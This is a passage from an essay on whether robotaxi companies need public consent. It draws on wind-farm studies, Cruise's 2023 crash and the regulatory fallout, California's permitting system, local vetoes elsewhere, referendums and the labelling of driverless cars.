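### Does support recover afterwards?

Researchers have often described attitudes to wind farms as U-shaped. People like the idea of wind farms until someone proposes one nearby, then turn against it, and come round once it is running. Robotaxi companies could conclude from this that they can wait out the anger.

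Liebe and colleagues found some support for it. People who already had turbines nearby rated the imaginary wind farms higher than people who had none, by 1.01 points in Germany and 0.66 in Poland. That is about twice the effect of having a say in planning, but people were not randomly assigned to live near turbines. People who did not know whether they had turbines nearby were also more accepting, by 0.72 points in Germany and 0.45 in Poland, though the Polish figure is less certain. Experience can hardly have reassured this group, so perhaps they cared less.

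The American survey asked residents what they thought now and what they remembered thinking before construction. Among those who had known about the plans, the average barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.58 on a five-point scale, but fewer people were neutral. The share with a positive attitude rose from 46% to 58%, and the share with a negative one rose from about 8% to 12%.

Residents who arrived after construction began were happier, at 3.90, than those already living there, at 3.55. People who hate turbines are unlikely to buy a house beside one. A community can therefore become more accepting without anyone changing their mind, as newcomers who do not object replace residents who do. Something similar could happen in cities with many robotaxis, although people rarely choose where to live based on the taxis there.

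### What Cruise did not say

The best-known collapse of a robotaxi company, that of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, began with a crash in downtown San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who had entered a crosswalk against a red light, throwing her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

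The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Executives became fixated on correcting these reports, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the state utilities commission. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The company planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it.

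| Audience | What they learned in the first briefings |
|---|---|
| Reporters | Saw a video that stopped before the Cruise car hit her, and heard nothing about the dragging |
| Mayor's office and state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise tried to play the full video over a faulty connection, and nobody mentioned the dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The same, but Cruise sent it the full video later that day |
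| City transport, police and fire departments | Saw the full video and discussed the dragging |
| State utilities commission | Did not see the video, having declined an offer to watch it, according to Cruise employees |

This account largely reflects the company's side. Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff but no regulators. Two employees also reported hearing second-hand that a colleague had been relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

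The DMV then asked for a complete video. On 13 October Cruise showed DMV officials a longer video that left out the camera angles showing the dragging most clearly, and the officials insisted on the original. Three days later they accused the company of misleading them. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise vehicles could not respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian, and that the company's omission had made their safety harder to judge.

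Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Chapman reports in *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (2024). Its chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November, and in December it laid off about 900 people, a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had tried to deceive them. That conclusion looks generous given that Cruise admitted in November 2024 to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. Cruise's written report the day after the crash left out the dragging, and a second report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*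 (2024).

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, thinks the public had the clearest grievance. Whatever happened in the meetings with regulators, Cruise told reporters part of the story and decided not to correct it. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) also objects to the common claim that Cruise had to "rebuild" trust, because it implies that the company had trust to lose. He would rather ask whether a company is *trustworthy*, which depends on how it behaves, than whether people trust it.

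### Why General Motors gave up

In December 2024, 14 months after the crash, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. The company cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year (General Motors, 2024). Its announcement did not mention the crash or public trust.

GM had real financial reasons to stop funding Cruise. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit* (2024) reports that Cruise had lost more than $10 billion from operations since 2016 while bringing in less than $500 million in revenue. Ford had closed its own autonomous driving venture, Argo AI, two years earlier because it expected no profit for years, even though Argo had no comparable scandal.

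The penalties for the cover-up totaled about 0.02% of what Cruise had lost on operations. The company paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle the criminal charge and $112,500 to the utilities commission. The last sum was the legal maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024).

The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did because Cruise lost time. General Motors cut its spending on Cruise after the crash, while Waymo kept its permits and opened its Los Angeles service to everyone less than a month before General Motors quit. The competition that General Motors cited was partly a result of Cruise's absence.

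Cost is the best explanation of why Cruise closed, and the crash and the concealment help explain the timing. A more patient owner might have funded a return to service, though General Motors might eventually have given up even without the crash. It is harder to separate the effects of the safety problem and the dishonesty, because the DMV cited both when it suspended Cruise. Nobody can tell whether it would have done so if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning.

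Cruise's loss of its permit is poor evidence that a robotaxi company needs the consent of residents. San Franciscans had protested all summer, but the state still let Cruise expand. Cruise lost its permit when officials decided that its cars were unsafe and that they could not trust what the company told them. Waymo, which had no more consent from pedestrians than Cruise did, kept operating.

### Cars against pedestrians

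The private car fits even less well with the view that technologies need public approval before they can spread. The historian Peter Norton describes its arrival in American cities in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In the early 1920s, people still walked across streets wherever they liked, and children played in them. Cars killed more than 200,000 Americans over the decade, many of them pedestrians in cities. Mourners held parades and put up monuments to dead children, and newspaper cartoons showed drivers as murderers.

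In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. The proposal alarmed the car industry, which campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected the law by a wide margin.

Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs then set out to change what people thought streets were for. They popularised "jaywalker", an insult for a country bumpkin who did not know how to walk in a city, and supported rules that confined pedestrians to crosswalks. Los Angeles adopted such rules in 1925, and a model law for other cities followed in 1928. Within a generation, people had come to think that a child killed while playing in the road should not have been there.

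The car industry worked hard to win public legitimacy, and succeeded largely by changing the norms by which people judged cars. It also gained allies as the number of passenger cars registered in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1929, because many people who might have objected as pedestrians became drivers. Cincinnati's voters had some say, but only on one safety device and after a lopsided campaign.

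Robotaxi companies have so far adapted to pedestrians much more than early motorists did, since their cars stop for anyone who steps into the road. In a crowded city, this slows the cars down considerably. If companies later ask for stricter penalties for people who walk in front of their cars, or for pedestrians to carry electronic tags, they will be following the auto industry of the 1920s, which lobbied for laws against jaywalking.

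### Crops that Europe would not eat

Public opposition sometimes holds a technology back. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. The purée was clearly labelled and cheap, and it sold well. By 1999, after much hostile press coverage and campaigning, supermarkets and food manufacturers were competing to remove GM ingredients from their products. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

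Britain then held a national debate in 2003, with hundreds of meetings and about 37,000 completed feedback forms. More than half of the people who returned a form never wanted genetically modified crops grown in the country, although people with strong views were the most likely to fill one in. The government still approved a modified maize the next year, subject to conditions. Its developer, Bayer, abandoned the crop within weeks because the conditions and delays had made it uneconomic. As with Cruise, public hostility had helped create the commercial reasons for the company's withdrawal.

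Farmers in the European Union still grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, a maize found mostly in Spain, though European livestock eat large amounts of imported modified soya. Scientific bodies repeatedly found approved modified crops no riskier to eat than ordinary ones, but most European governments later used a 2015 law to ban growing them. A good crash record may not protect Waymo from a similar reversal.

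Opponents of genetically modified food were also supermarket customers, so they could refuse to buy it, and supermarkets noticed. A pedestrian who has never hailed a robotaxi cannot boycott one and has to work through a regulator, a court or elected officials, as the Massachusetts drivers' union did.

### Useful consent and owed consent

These cases give the practical argument for consent only moderate support. Giving people a say in planning makes them somewhat more accepting, and hostility can raise costs or delay permits. But cars spread through cities where many people hated them, and Waymo has grown quickly without asking bystanders individually. A company that sought consent only because it was useful could reasonably stop seeking it wherever it had a friendly regulator and enough riders.

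The practical argument also gives companies a reason to create the mere appearance of consent. In the German and Polish experiment, people became more accepting after reading that citizens would have a say, even though no citizen had yet influenced a decision. If a consultation held for show wins as much goodwill as a real one, a company interested only in goodwill will choose the cheaper one.

The moral argument is that people are owed a say whether or not it helps the company. If that is right, Waymo's success doesn't refute it, just as a builder can't justify putting a shed on a neighbour's land by pointing out that it is still standing. The argument also holds where asking would delay the cars, though any injuries they might have prevented in the meantime would count against asking, and evidence about adoption can't settle which matters more.

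This difference is easy to overlook because acceptance grows with time. Some people find that the cars are safer than they had feared, which is a good reason to change their minds. Others stop noticing the cars, come to depend on them, or give up objecting because it changes nothing. A poll taken ten years later might count all of these people as supporters, along with newcomers who have never known the street without robotaxis, even if none of them ever consented.

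Stockholm let residents get used to a congestion charge before asking them to vote on it. In January 2006, when only about a third of residents supported the idea, the city began charging drivers to enter the centre. Traffic fell noticeably. The charge stopped at the end of July, as planned, and in a referendum that September about 53% of valid votes were in favour. Familiarity with the charge had probably changed some minds, but it was no longer in force when residents voted, so they had to choose to bring it back.

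## Who can say yes or no on behalf of everyone?

About 47% of the valid votes in Stockholm's referendum were against the congestion charge, and the drivers who cast them have had to pay it since it became permanent in 2007. Few people would say those drivers agreed to the charge, but most would accept that the city could impose it. Collective consent is the usual alternative to asking every pedestrian about robotaxis because it works the same way. One body gives permission for everybody, so no single objector can close a street to robotaxis. Its defenders still have to explain why that permission binds people who refused, and how large a group one body may speak for.

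### Does losing a vote count as agreeing?

In the *Second Treatise*, Locke argued that anyone who joins a political community agrees to let its majority decide, because a community that waited for unanimous consent could hardly ever act. Illness and business alone would keep many people away from the meeting. This early version of the paralysis objection is a good reason to have majority rule. But it establishes the losers' consent only if they chose to join, and most people are born into a city or state. Hume's passenger, carried aboard a ship in his sleep, would be no more bound by a vote of the crew than by the captain's orders.

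A better defence of majority rule does not claim that the losers consent. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that when people disagree but need a common decision, majority rule respects them by counting each person's view equally. A San Diego pedestrian who lost a fair vote on robotaxis would still have refused them, but she could not complain that her refusal wasn't counted. "Collective consent" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the group can give permission even when some of its members refuse.

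This defence covers only questions that people have to settle together, such as whether cars may use a street. A vote in favour of robotaxis would not by itself give a company permission to keep footage that clearly shows a pedestrian's face, because people don't have to settle that question together.

Majority rule also counts a rider's mild preference for a cheaper trip as heavily as a wheelchair user's need for a clear curb cut.

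### Which public?

A vote cannot settle who should take part in it, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that question. Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*. One common answer is to include everyone the decision affects. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argues that this principle, taken strictly, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. For example, the man in Hong Kong who might have tripped over Thomson's log would get a say in whether D could leave it there.

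Stockholm's 2006 vote on a congestion charge illustrates the boundary problem of deciding whose votes count. Voters in the city approved the charge. More than a dozen neighbouring municipalities, home to many of the commuters who would pay it, held their own votes, and about 60% of those voters rejected it. Whether the public had approved the charge depended on whether those municipalities were included.

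The choice of group matters even more for robotaxis in California. San Francisco has about 2% of the state's population. Even if every resident had voted against robotaxis in a statewide referendum, the votes of 52% of other Californians would have been enough to approve them. Yet most of the state's testing and driverless service took place in San Francisco, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

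A smaller electorate also has problems. A single block can divert cars to the next street, as happened in Palo Alto, and a city vote excludes commuters who walk its sidewalks every working day. Trust also varies within a city, depending on how people encounter the cars. A University of California, Berkeley survey, cited in the Assembly's paper, found that 72.5% of robotaxi riders in San Francisco trusted the cars, compared with 51% of pedestrians and cyclists and 47% of other drivers.

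### How California decides

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars may drive without a person inside, and on which roads. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Waymo needed both permissions for San Diego. The DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, but the company still had to wait for the commission's approval, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

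Neither agency needs a city's agreement. The state's Vehicle Code applies uniformly, and cities can't make their own rules on matters it covers unless it expressly lets them. Cities license taxis, but state law treats robotaxis as charter carriers, a category that includes limousines, so the commission licenses them instead. Under the DMV's 2018 rules, companies had to tell local authorities in writing where and when they would test. This gave the authorities notice, in the sense used earlier, but no power to refuse.

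In January 2023, for example, San Francisco's county transport authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. Its letter described 911 calls about erratic driving and about cars that had blocked lanes for a few minutes to hours. Reported failures clustered downtown, at intersections and on streets with bus routes or bicycle lanes.

On 10 August 2023, after more than six hours of public comment, the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, said the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but he believed they had the potential to make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma voted no because she wanted more information about how the cars interfered with emergency crews.

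Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It judged that too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead. About six weeks later, a crash led to Cruise losing its driverless permits.

### Is a permit the public's agreement?

The commission had legal authority to make its decision, so in that sense the public had authorised it, but only very indirectly. Voters elect a governor, who appoints the commissioners for six-year terms with the state senate's approval. Gavin Newsom had appointed all of them and could not run for a third term, so voters could not punish him for the decision at the next election. The underlying law dates from 2012, when hardly anyone had seen a self-driving car. It allowed testing with a driver and required the DMV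 to write the rules for what came later.

The division of work also leaves a gap. The DMV assesses whether a company's cars are safe to drive, and the commission's goals for the programme concern passengers' safety, access to transport and pollution. No one has to determine whether Californians want these cars on their streets at all, given the effects on work, filming and the use of the sidewalk. A permit is much better evidence that the cars meet the state's standards than that the public has consented to their use.

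In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. This majority seems willing to let an agency decide, as long as it sets real requirements. The Assembly's paper, which reports the poll, does not specify what requirements people had in mind.

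### Powers for emergencies, but not for residents

Cities have tried to get more control. In 2024, state senator Dave Cortese proposed SB 915, a bill that would have let cities license and limit robotaxi services. Damon Conklin, a lobbyist for the League of California Cities, suggested caps on the number of vehicles and buffer zones around places like schools, according to *Sacramento jumps into California's robotaxi wars*. Technology companies opposed local control, and Cortese withdrew the bill in the Assembly that summer.

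The legislature did pass a narrower law that year, AB 1777, after San Francisco's emergency services complained about the cars. It lets emergency officials send a company an *emergency geofencing* message, an electronic order that marks out an area for its cars to leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The order lasts as long as the official specifies and can be extended, according to the California DMV. If its cars violate the order, the company risks permit restrictions or a suspension, Sierra Daily News reports.

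This is the strongest power California gives to anyone local, and it works much like an opt-out for a whole street. A fire captain can use it to clear Waymo's cars from a block in two minutes. But officials can use it only for a public safety problem and only while the problem lasts, and residents cannot use it even if they all agree.

Police can also issue a notice when an autonomous car breaks a traffic law, including a local one. The company must forward the notice to the DMV, but the law sets no penalty, and according to the Assembly's paper, it was unclear what the DMV would do with the notice.

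A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why cities wanted more authority over autonomous vehicles. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Three days after that rule took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's Fourth of July fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). City supervisors had questioned Waymo at a public hearing in March but could not give it orders.

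### San Diego asks for a say

On 15 January 2026, before the service began in San Diego, the board of the Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys, voted 12–1 to oppose driverless services without local oversight. It asked the state to restore "the right of communities to vote" on whether the cars may operate (Times of San Diego, 2026). Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who had pushed for the resolution, complained that taxi drivers "jump through endless hoops" while Waymo faced only "a 20-day desk review."

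Besides his democratic reasons, he wanted to protect drivers' jobs, and Molnar, in the San Diego Union-Tribune, described him as seeking local control in order to stop Waymo. People who ask for a vote often expect to win it. That expectation does not weaken their claim to a vote, but a city is not really asking its residents if it would accept only one answer.

The state commission gave its final approval in August, according to *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego* (Aere, 2026). On 14 September the city council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars can operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution was not legally binding on Waymo, which opened its service to everyone on 14 October.

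The council was open to some central rules. Before the vote, KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026) reported that the council's resolution would also support a bill in Congress requiring companies to coordinate with emergency services nationwide.

In November, California withdrew part of the permission it had given Waymo. Three Waymos drove into a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways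 amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return.

The DMV could impose such a narrow ban because rules it had adopted in April let it restrict a company's fleet size, area, type of road or hours, or require a person on board, instead of choosing between a full suspension and nothing. The ban applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply.

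The freeway ban is the best evidence that a state permit can protect bystanders, because the DMV acted within six days and targeted the roads where the cars had failed. But Waymo had already pulled its cars off freeways in May over the same problem, so the DMV was responding to a fix that had not worked. Other drivers on those freeways had no part in the decision and did not know about it until 17 November, when the DMV announced the ban six days after imposing it.

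On the day of that announcement, a Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks in downtown San Diego. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed through one of the barriers, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. There are no reports that a train hit it. The trolleys belong to the transit system whose board had asked for local oversight in January. Local transport officials renewed their demand the next day (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*), but the state has not granted it.

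### Places where a city can refuse

Other governments do give cities a veto. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, national authorities grant permits for automated passenger services. Section 85 bars them from granting one for a service resembling a taxi or private hire car unless the local licensing authority consents. Before granting any permit, the national authorities must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities it is likely to affect substantially.

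This is closer to collective consent than California's system, but the consent comes from the licensing authority rather than from residents. In London, that authority is Transport for London, which covers the whole capital. Neither the borough that contains Elder Street nor its residents have a veto. Section 85 covers only passenger services. Waymo could map Elder Street with safety drivers before it had a passenger permit because ordinary British law already allowed such tests.

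Since 2016, companies that want to test autonomous vehicles in Massachusetts have had to agree on terms with both the state and the municipalities involved. Boston first limited nuTonomy, a local start-up, to testing in a small industrial park, then expanded the area in stages. After the Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018, companies paused their tests at the city's request. Some Boston leaders have since proposed an outright ban, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026).

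New York requires a human operator behind the wheel, and New York City issues its own testing permits on top of the state's. In August 2025 the city let Waymo test up to eight cars with a specialist in each. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed state permits for limited commercial services outside the city, on the condition that companies show local support. Companies would presumably have tried to show it with endorsements rather than a vote. Hochul withdrew the plan a month later because the legislature did not back it.

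Cities often have more power over sidewalk robots than over self-driving cars. In December 2017 San Francisco, which could not restrict self-driving cars, limited each company to testing three delivery robots and set a citywide limit of nine. The tests had to take place in industrial areas with a person walking nearby. Toronto went further in 2021 and banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bicycle lanes, after its accessibility advisory committee warned that the robots would endanger people with disabilities. The committee could only advise, but it gave people with disabilities, who had the most to lose, more influence than their numbers would have given them in a referendum.

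| Place and machine | Who must agree | Can the city or local authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| California, robotaxis | Two state agencies | No |
| Great Britain, taxi-like services | National authority and local licensing authority | Yes |
| Massachusetts, test cars | State and municipality | Yes |
| New York City, test cars | State and city | Yes |
| San Francisco, delivery robots | City | Yes, and it set strict limits |
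| Toronto, delivery robots | City | Yes, and it banned them |

Many American cities are closer to San Diego's position than to London's. Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. In May 2026, Philadelphia's council members complained that they had little power over driverless cars, while about 100 people rallied outside, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city's lack of power over driverless cars* (2026).

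### Congress could take the decision away from states

*Pre-emption* means that a higher level of government removes a lower level's power to regulate. States have already done this to cities, and Congress could do it to states. Federal law bars states from setting their own standards for any aspect of vehicle performance that a federal safety standard covers. No federal standard covers how well software drives, so states have been free to set their own.

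In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states and cities from regulating the design and performance of automated driving systems but left them in control of registration, insurance and traffic law. The Senate never voted on its own version. A House subcommittee narrowly approved a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026, but no such law appears to have passed. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both houses before the present Congress ends in early January.

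Much would depend on the wording of any future law. California's freeway ban is based on a judgement that Waymo's cars perform badly around construction, so a company could argue that the ban regulates performance. The state could answer that it was only controlling traffic on its own roads. If the company won, a bystander in San Diego would have to take her complaint to the federal government.

### Should the decision be central or local?

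Uniform rules reduce paperwork, since drivers don't need a separate licence for each of the 88 cities in Los Angeles County. They also prevent a few cities from breaking up a network that most want, as a few households could in the earlier example. If a robotaxi service had to cross 20 cities, and each independently had a 90% chance of approving it, the chance that all 20 would approve would be only 12% (0.9²⁰).

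Local governments have also used permits and similar powers to keep useful things out, as California's cities have done with housing. Molnar points out that San Diego has a history of opposing new forms of transport, usually on grounds of public safety. If robotaxis prevent injuries, a city that bans them leaves residents and visitors more exposed to human drivers, and the visitors can't vote there.

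Access is another reason for a single rule. Blind people and others who cannot drive may gain far more from robotaxis than the average voter, but a local majority can overlook them as easily as it can overlook a wheelchair user on the sidewalk. Several organisations for blind people supported the 2023 expansion in San Francisco. The San Diego Seniors Community Foundation called the transit board's vote "deeply disappointing" because more of the region's residents are growing old and want to stay in their homes.

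One argument for local decisions is that cities know how the cars affect their streets. San Francisco's officials could tell the state which streets the cars blocked because their own dispatchers and bus drivers had to deal with the blockages. The DMV learned about many stoppages only from social media and news reports until its 2026 rules required companies to report them. Local decisions also give more say to the people who encounter the cars every day.

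Another advantage is that cities could try different rules and compare the results, as the American judge Louis Brandeis said of states in 1932. They would need access to those results. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an article by a campaigner who wants a local say, says Waymo has redacted much of what it reports to California's utilities commission, including how long its cars' stoppages last and where they happen. Even complete data would need careful interpretation, because cities with different rules also differ in traffic, weather and public mood.

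These arguments mostly concern different decisions, and it seems a mistake to have one level of government make them all. Software's ability to recognise a pedestrian does not vary from one city to the next, and a national or state agency can test it far better than a town council. Decisions about where empty cars wait at night, or how many may enter a crowded district during fireworks, depend heavily on the place. California's DMV can already limit fleets by area and hour. The legislature could let cities ask for such limits and require the DMV to give reasons when it refuses. That would still not give cities what San Diego's transit board wanted, which was the right to refuse the whole service.

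### Asking the public directly

Consultation is the most common way to involve the public, but it is the weakest form of permission. The California DMV says it invited comments on its 2026 rules three times, for about 45 days in the spring of 2025 and about 15 days each in December and January. It also held a workshop and a hearing, and it changed the text in response. The rules allow heavy driverless trucks for the first time, and in August the Teamsters (2026), a union that represents truck drivers, sued to overturn that part, arguing that such a decision "must involve public input and transparency." The union has an obvious motive for attacking the process because it lost the argument, but its lawsuit also shows that an agency can listen carefully to everyone through three rounds of comments and still not know whether most people agree.

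Citizens' panels produce better-informed opinions because they give a group chosen to resemble the population evidence and time before asking for its conclusions. The UK government commissioned a public dialogue of this kind on self-driving vehicles, which reported in 2019. Participants discussed the technology with specialists at workshops and set out conditions for accepting it. They wanted the vehicles to be proven safe, open to everyone and good for jobs, with clear rules on who is responsible after a crash and an independent body to oversee them.

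The dialogue is useful evidence of what people care about once they have thought about the issue. Participants were not asked to authorise anything, and ministers could ignore their answers. Even a panel with the power to decide would have trouble consenting for others. A random sample of 150 people can estimate a population's opinion to within about eight percentage points, but the rest of the population did not choose them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that letting such a panel decide would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. A panel can show how ordinary people would answer after hearing the evidence, so it tests hypothetical consent.

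A referendum gives everyone in the chosen area a vote. In April 2023, Paris asked its residents whether to keep rental electric scooters, and 89% of those who voted said no. The scooters were gone by September, so pedestrians who had complained about them on the sidewalk got what they wanted. But only about 7.5% of registered voters took part, so fewer than 7% decided the matter for everybody. Younger people, who used the scooters most, were less likely to vote, and people from the suburbs who rode them in the city had no vote.

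Voters are also better placed to answer some questions than others. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right. With 101 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, that falls to 16%. Nobody can judge crash rates from the sidewalk, so a large electorate could be confidently wrong about them. But no agency is an expert on whether safer roads are worth more filming and fewer driving jobs, because that depends on what people value.

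Since 2010, Oregon has combined a citizen panel with a public vote on some ballot measures. About two dozen randomly selected voters spend several days questioning supporters, opponents and experts. They then write a one-page statement of the most important facts and arguments, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to voters. All voters still decide the measure. A city could do the same before a vote on robotaxis, but only if its state allowed the result to take effect. The statement could include crash figures and the share of miles driven without passengers.

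## If bystanders cannot be asked one by one, what are they owed instead?

A pedestrian who loses even a well-informed vote will still encounter the cars without having agreed to them. With informed consent, she would have known what she was facing and could have refused a machine that was not safe enough, negotiated compensation in case it hurt her, and changed her mind later. No single substitute provides all of this, but notice, protection, redress and control can each provide part of it.

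### Telling people what they are facing

According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026), NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, proposed standard lights for cars that drive themselves on 23 October 2026. A car would have four to eight cyan lamps that glow steadily whenever the software is driving and nobody has to watch the road. But Potter points out in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without the lamps would still be legal.

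A pedestrian who sees a lit lamp knows that the car is driving itself. But if lamps are optional and some robotaxis have none, a car without a lit lamp may or may not have a human driver, and she still has to look for one behind the windshield.

China's industry ministry has ordered carmakers to stop fitting similar turquoise lights to passenger cars, as Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026) reports. Li Auto introduced them in 2022 and most Chinese brands followed, but the national standard allows only white, yellow, amber and red lights. Other road users also complained that the lights were too bright, and some were at eye level, where they could distract drivers.

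Developers worry instead that people will take advantage of a car if they know nobody is driving it. Hsu (2016), in *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*, reported that Volvo planned to leave its first London test cars unmarked for this reason. Jack Stilgoe, who led the British survey project described earlier, told Space Daily (*UK public want self driving cars to be labelled*) that some developers also expect labels to confuse people.

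Confusion seems the more serious problem. A cyan lamp shows only whether the car is driving itself, so a pedestrian who thinks it means "this car will stop for me" could be badly wrong. Standard signals would help. Tim Wouda, a manager at the mapping company HERE, called in its *Debate worth having* for "a common language" between vehicles and the people around them.

The usual reply to developers is that people are entitled to know what they are facing, even if a few misuse the knowledge. Most respondents in the British and American surveys agreed. California already applies a similar principle online. Since 2019 it has banned the use of undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way.

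Notice also helps pedestrians, because someone who knows that a car has no driver can stop trying to catch the driver's eye. She may not be able to tell that it is driverless from the way it moves. In *Turing in the driver's seat* (2020), 769 people watched video clips of lane changes and could barely tell which ones software had performed. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) found that some pedestrians did not recognise an autonomous vehicle in front of them. It also found that most pedestrians in groups did not look at the traffic if somebody else was already crossing, so they would have missed a signal lamp on the car too.

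If people do exploit labelled cars, much of the harm will be slower journeys for the company and its riders. That is a poor reason to hide a fact from people who bear some of the risk. The developers have a better case if exploitation causes crashes, for example when a robotaxi brakes hard for someone who steps out and the car behind hits it.

### Do labels change how people behave?

Jenness, Benedick and colleagues tested this for NHTSA on Maryland freeways in 2019 (*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, 2026). They drove a Cadillac that either looked ordinary or carried large signs that made it look like a self-driving car. An observer in the back seat recorded how passing drivers reacted, while sensors measured tailgating and close cut-ins.

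| What nearby drivers did | Ordinary appearance | "Self-driving" signs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looked at the car for more than two seconds | 3% | 30% |
| Looked surprised | 0.1% | 5% |
| Tailgated | 11% | 12% |
| Cut in closely | 12% | 13% |

The signs made drivers stare but did not significantly change how often they tailgated or cut in. The study recorded only 168 close cut-ins, too few to rule out a modest increase. The staring could be dangerous, because earlier research linked glances of more than two seconds away from the road to a higher risk of crashing. People in 28 passing vehicles appeared to take photographs. Much of this attention was probably due to novelty, since hardly any of these drivers would have seen a self-driving car before.

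One result goes against the fear that drivers will bully cars labelled as automated. About 10% of following drivers tailgated the car when an extra sign on it read "Automation ON", compared with 14% when the sign read "Automation OFF".

*Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020) also found no effect when 38 people in a German driving simulator followed automated cars with and without a cyan strip. Two thirds of them still wanted real automated cars to be marked. The researchers had asked driving instructors about the signs on their own cars. Of the 40 who gave usable answers, just over half preferred to drive without a sign, and about a quarter said other drivers took more risks around a marked car.

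People's beliefs about the cars may matter more than the label. According to *In the driver's mind* (2024), drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars in two studies where they had been told how such cars behave, but not in studies where they had been told nothing. In a survey of 493 people in Australia, described in *Wait or cross?* (2026), respondents said they would be more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one. Labels could therefore have more effect once everybody knows that robotaxis stop for people.

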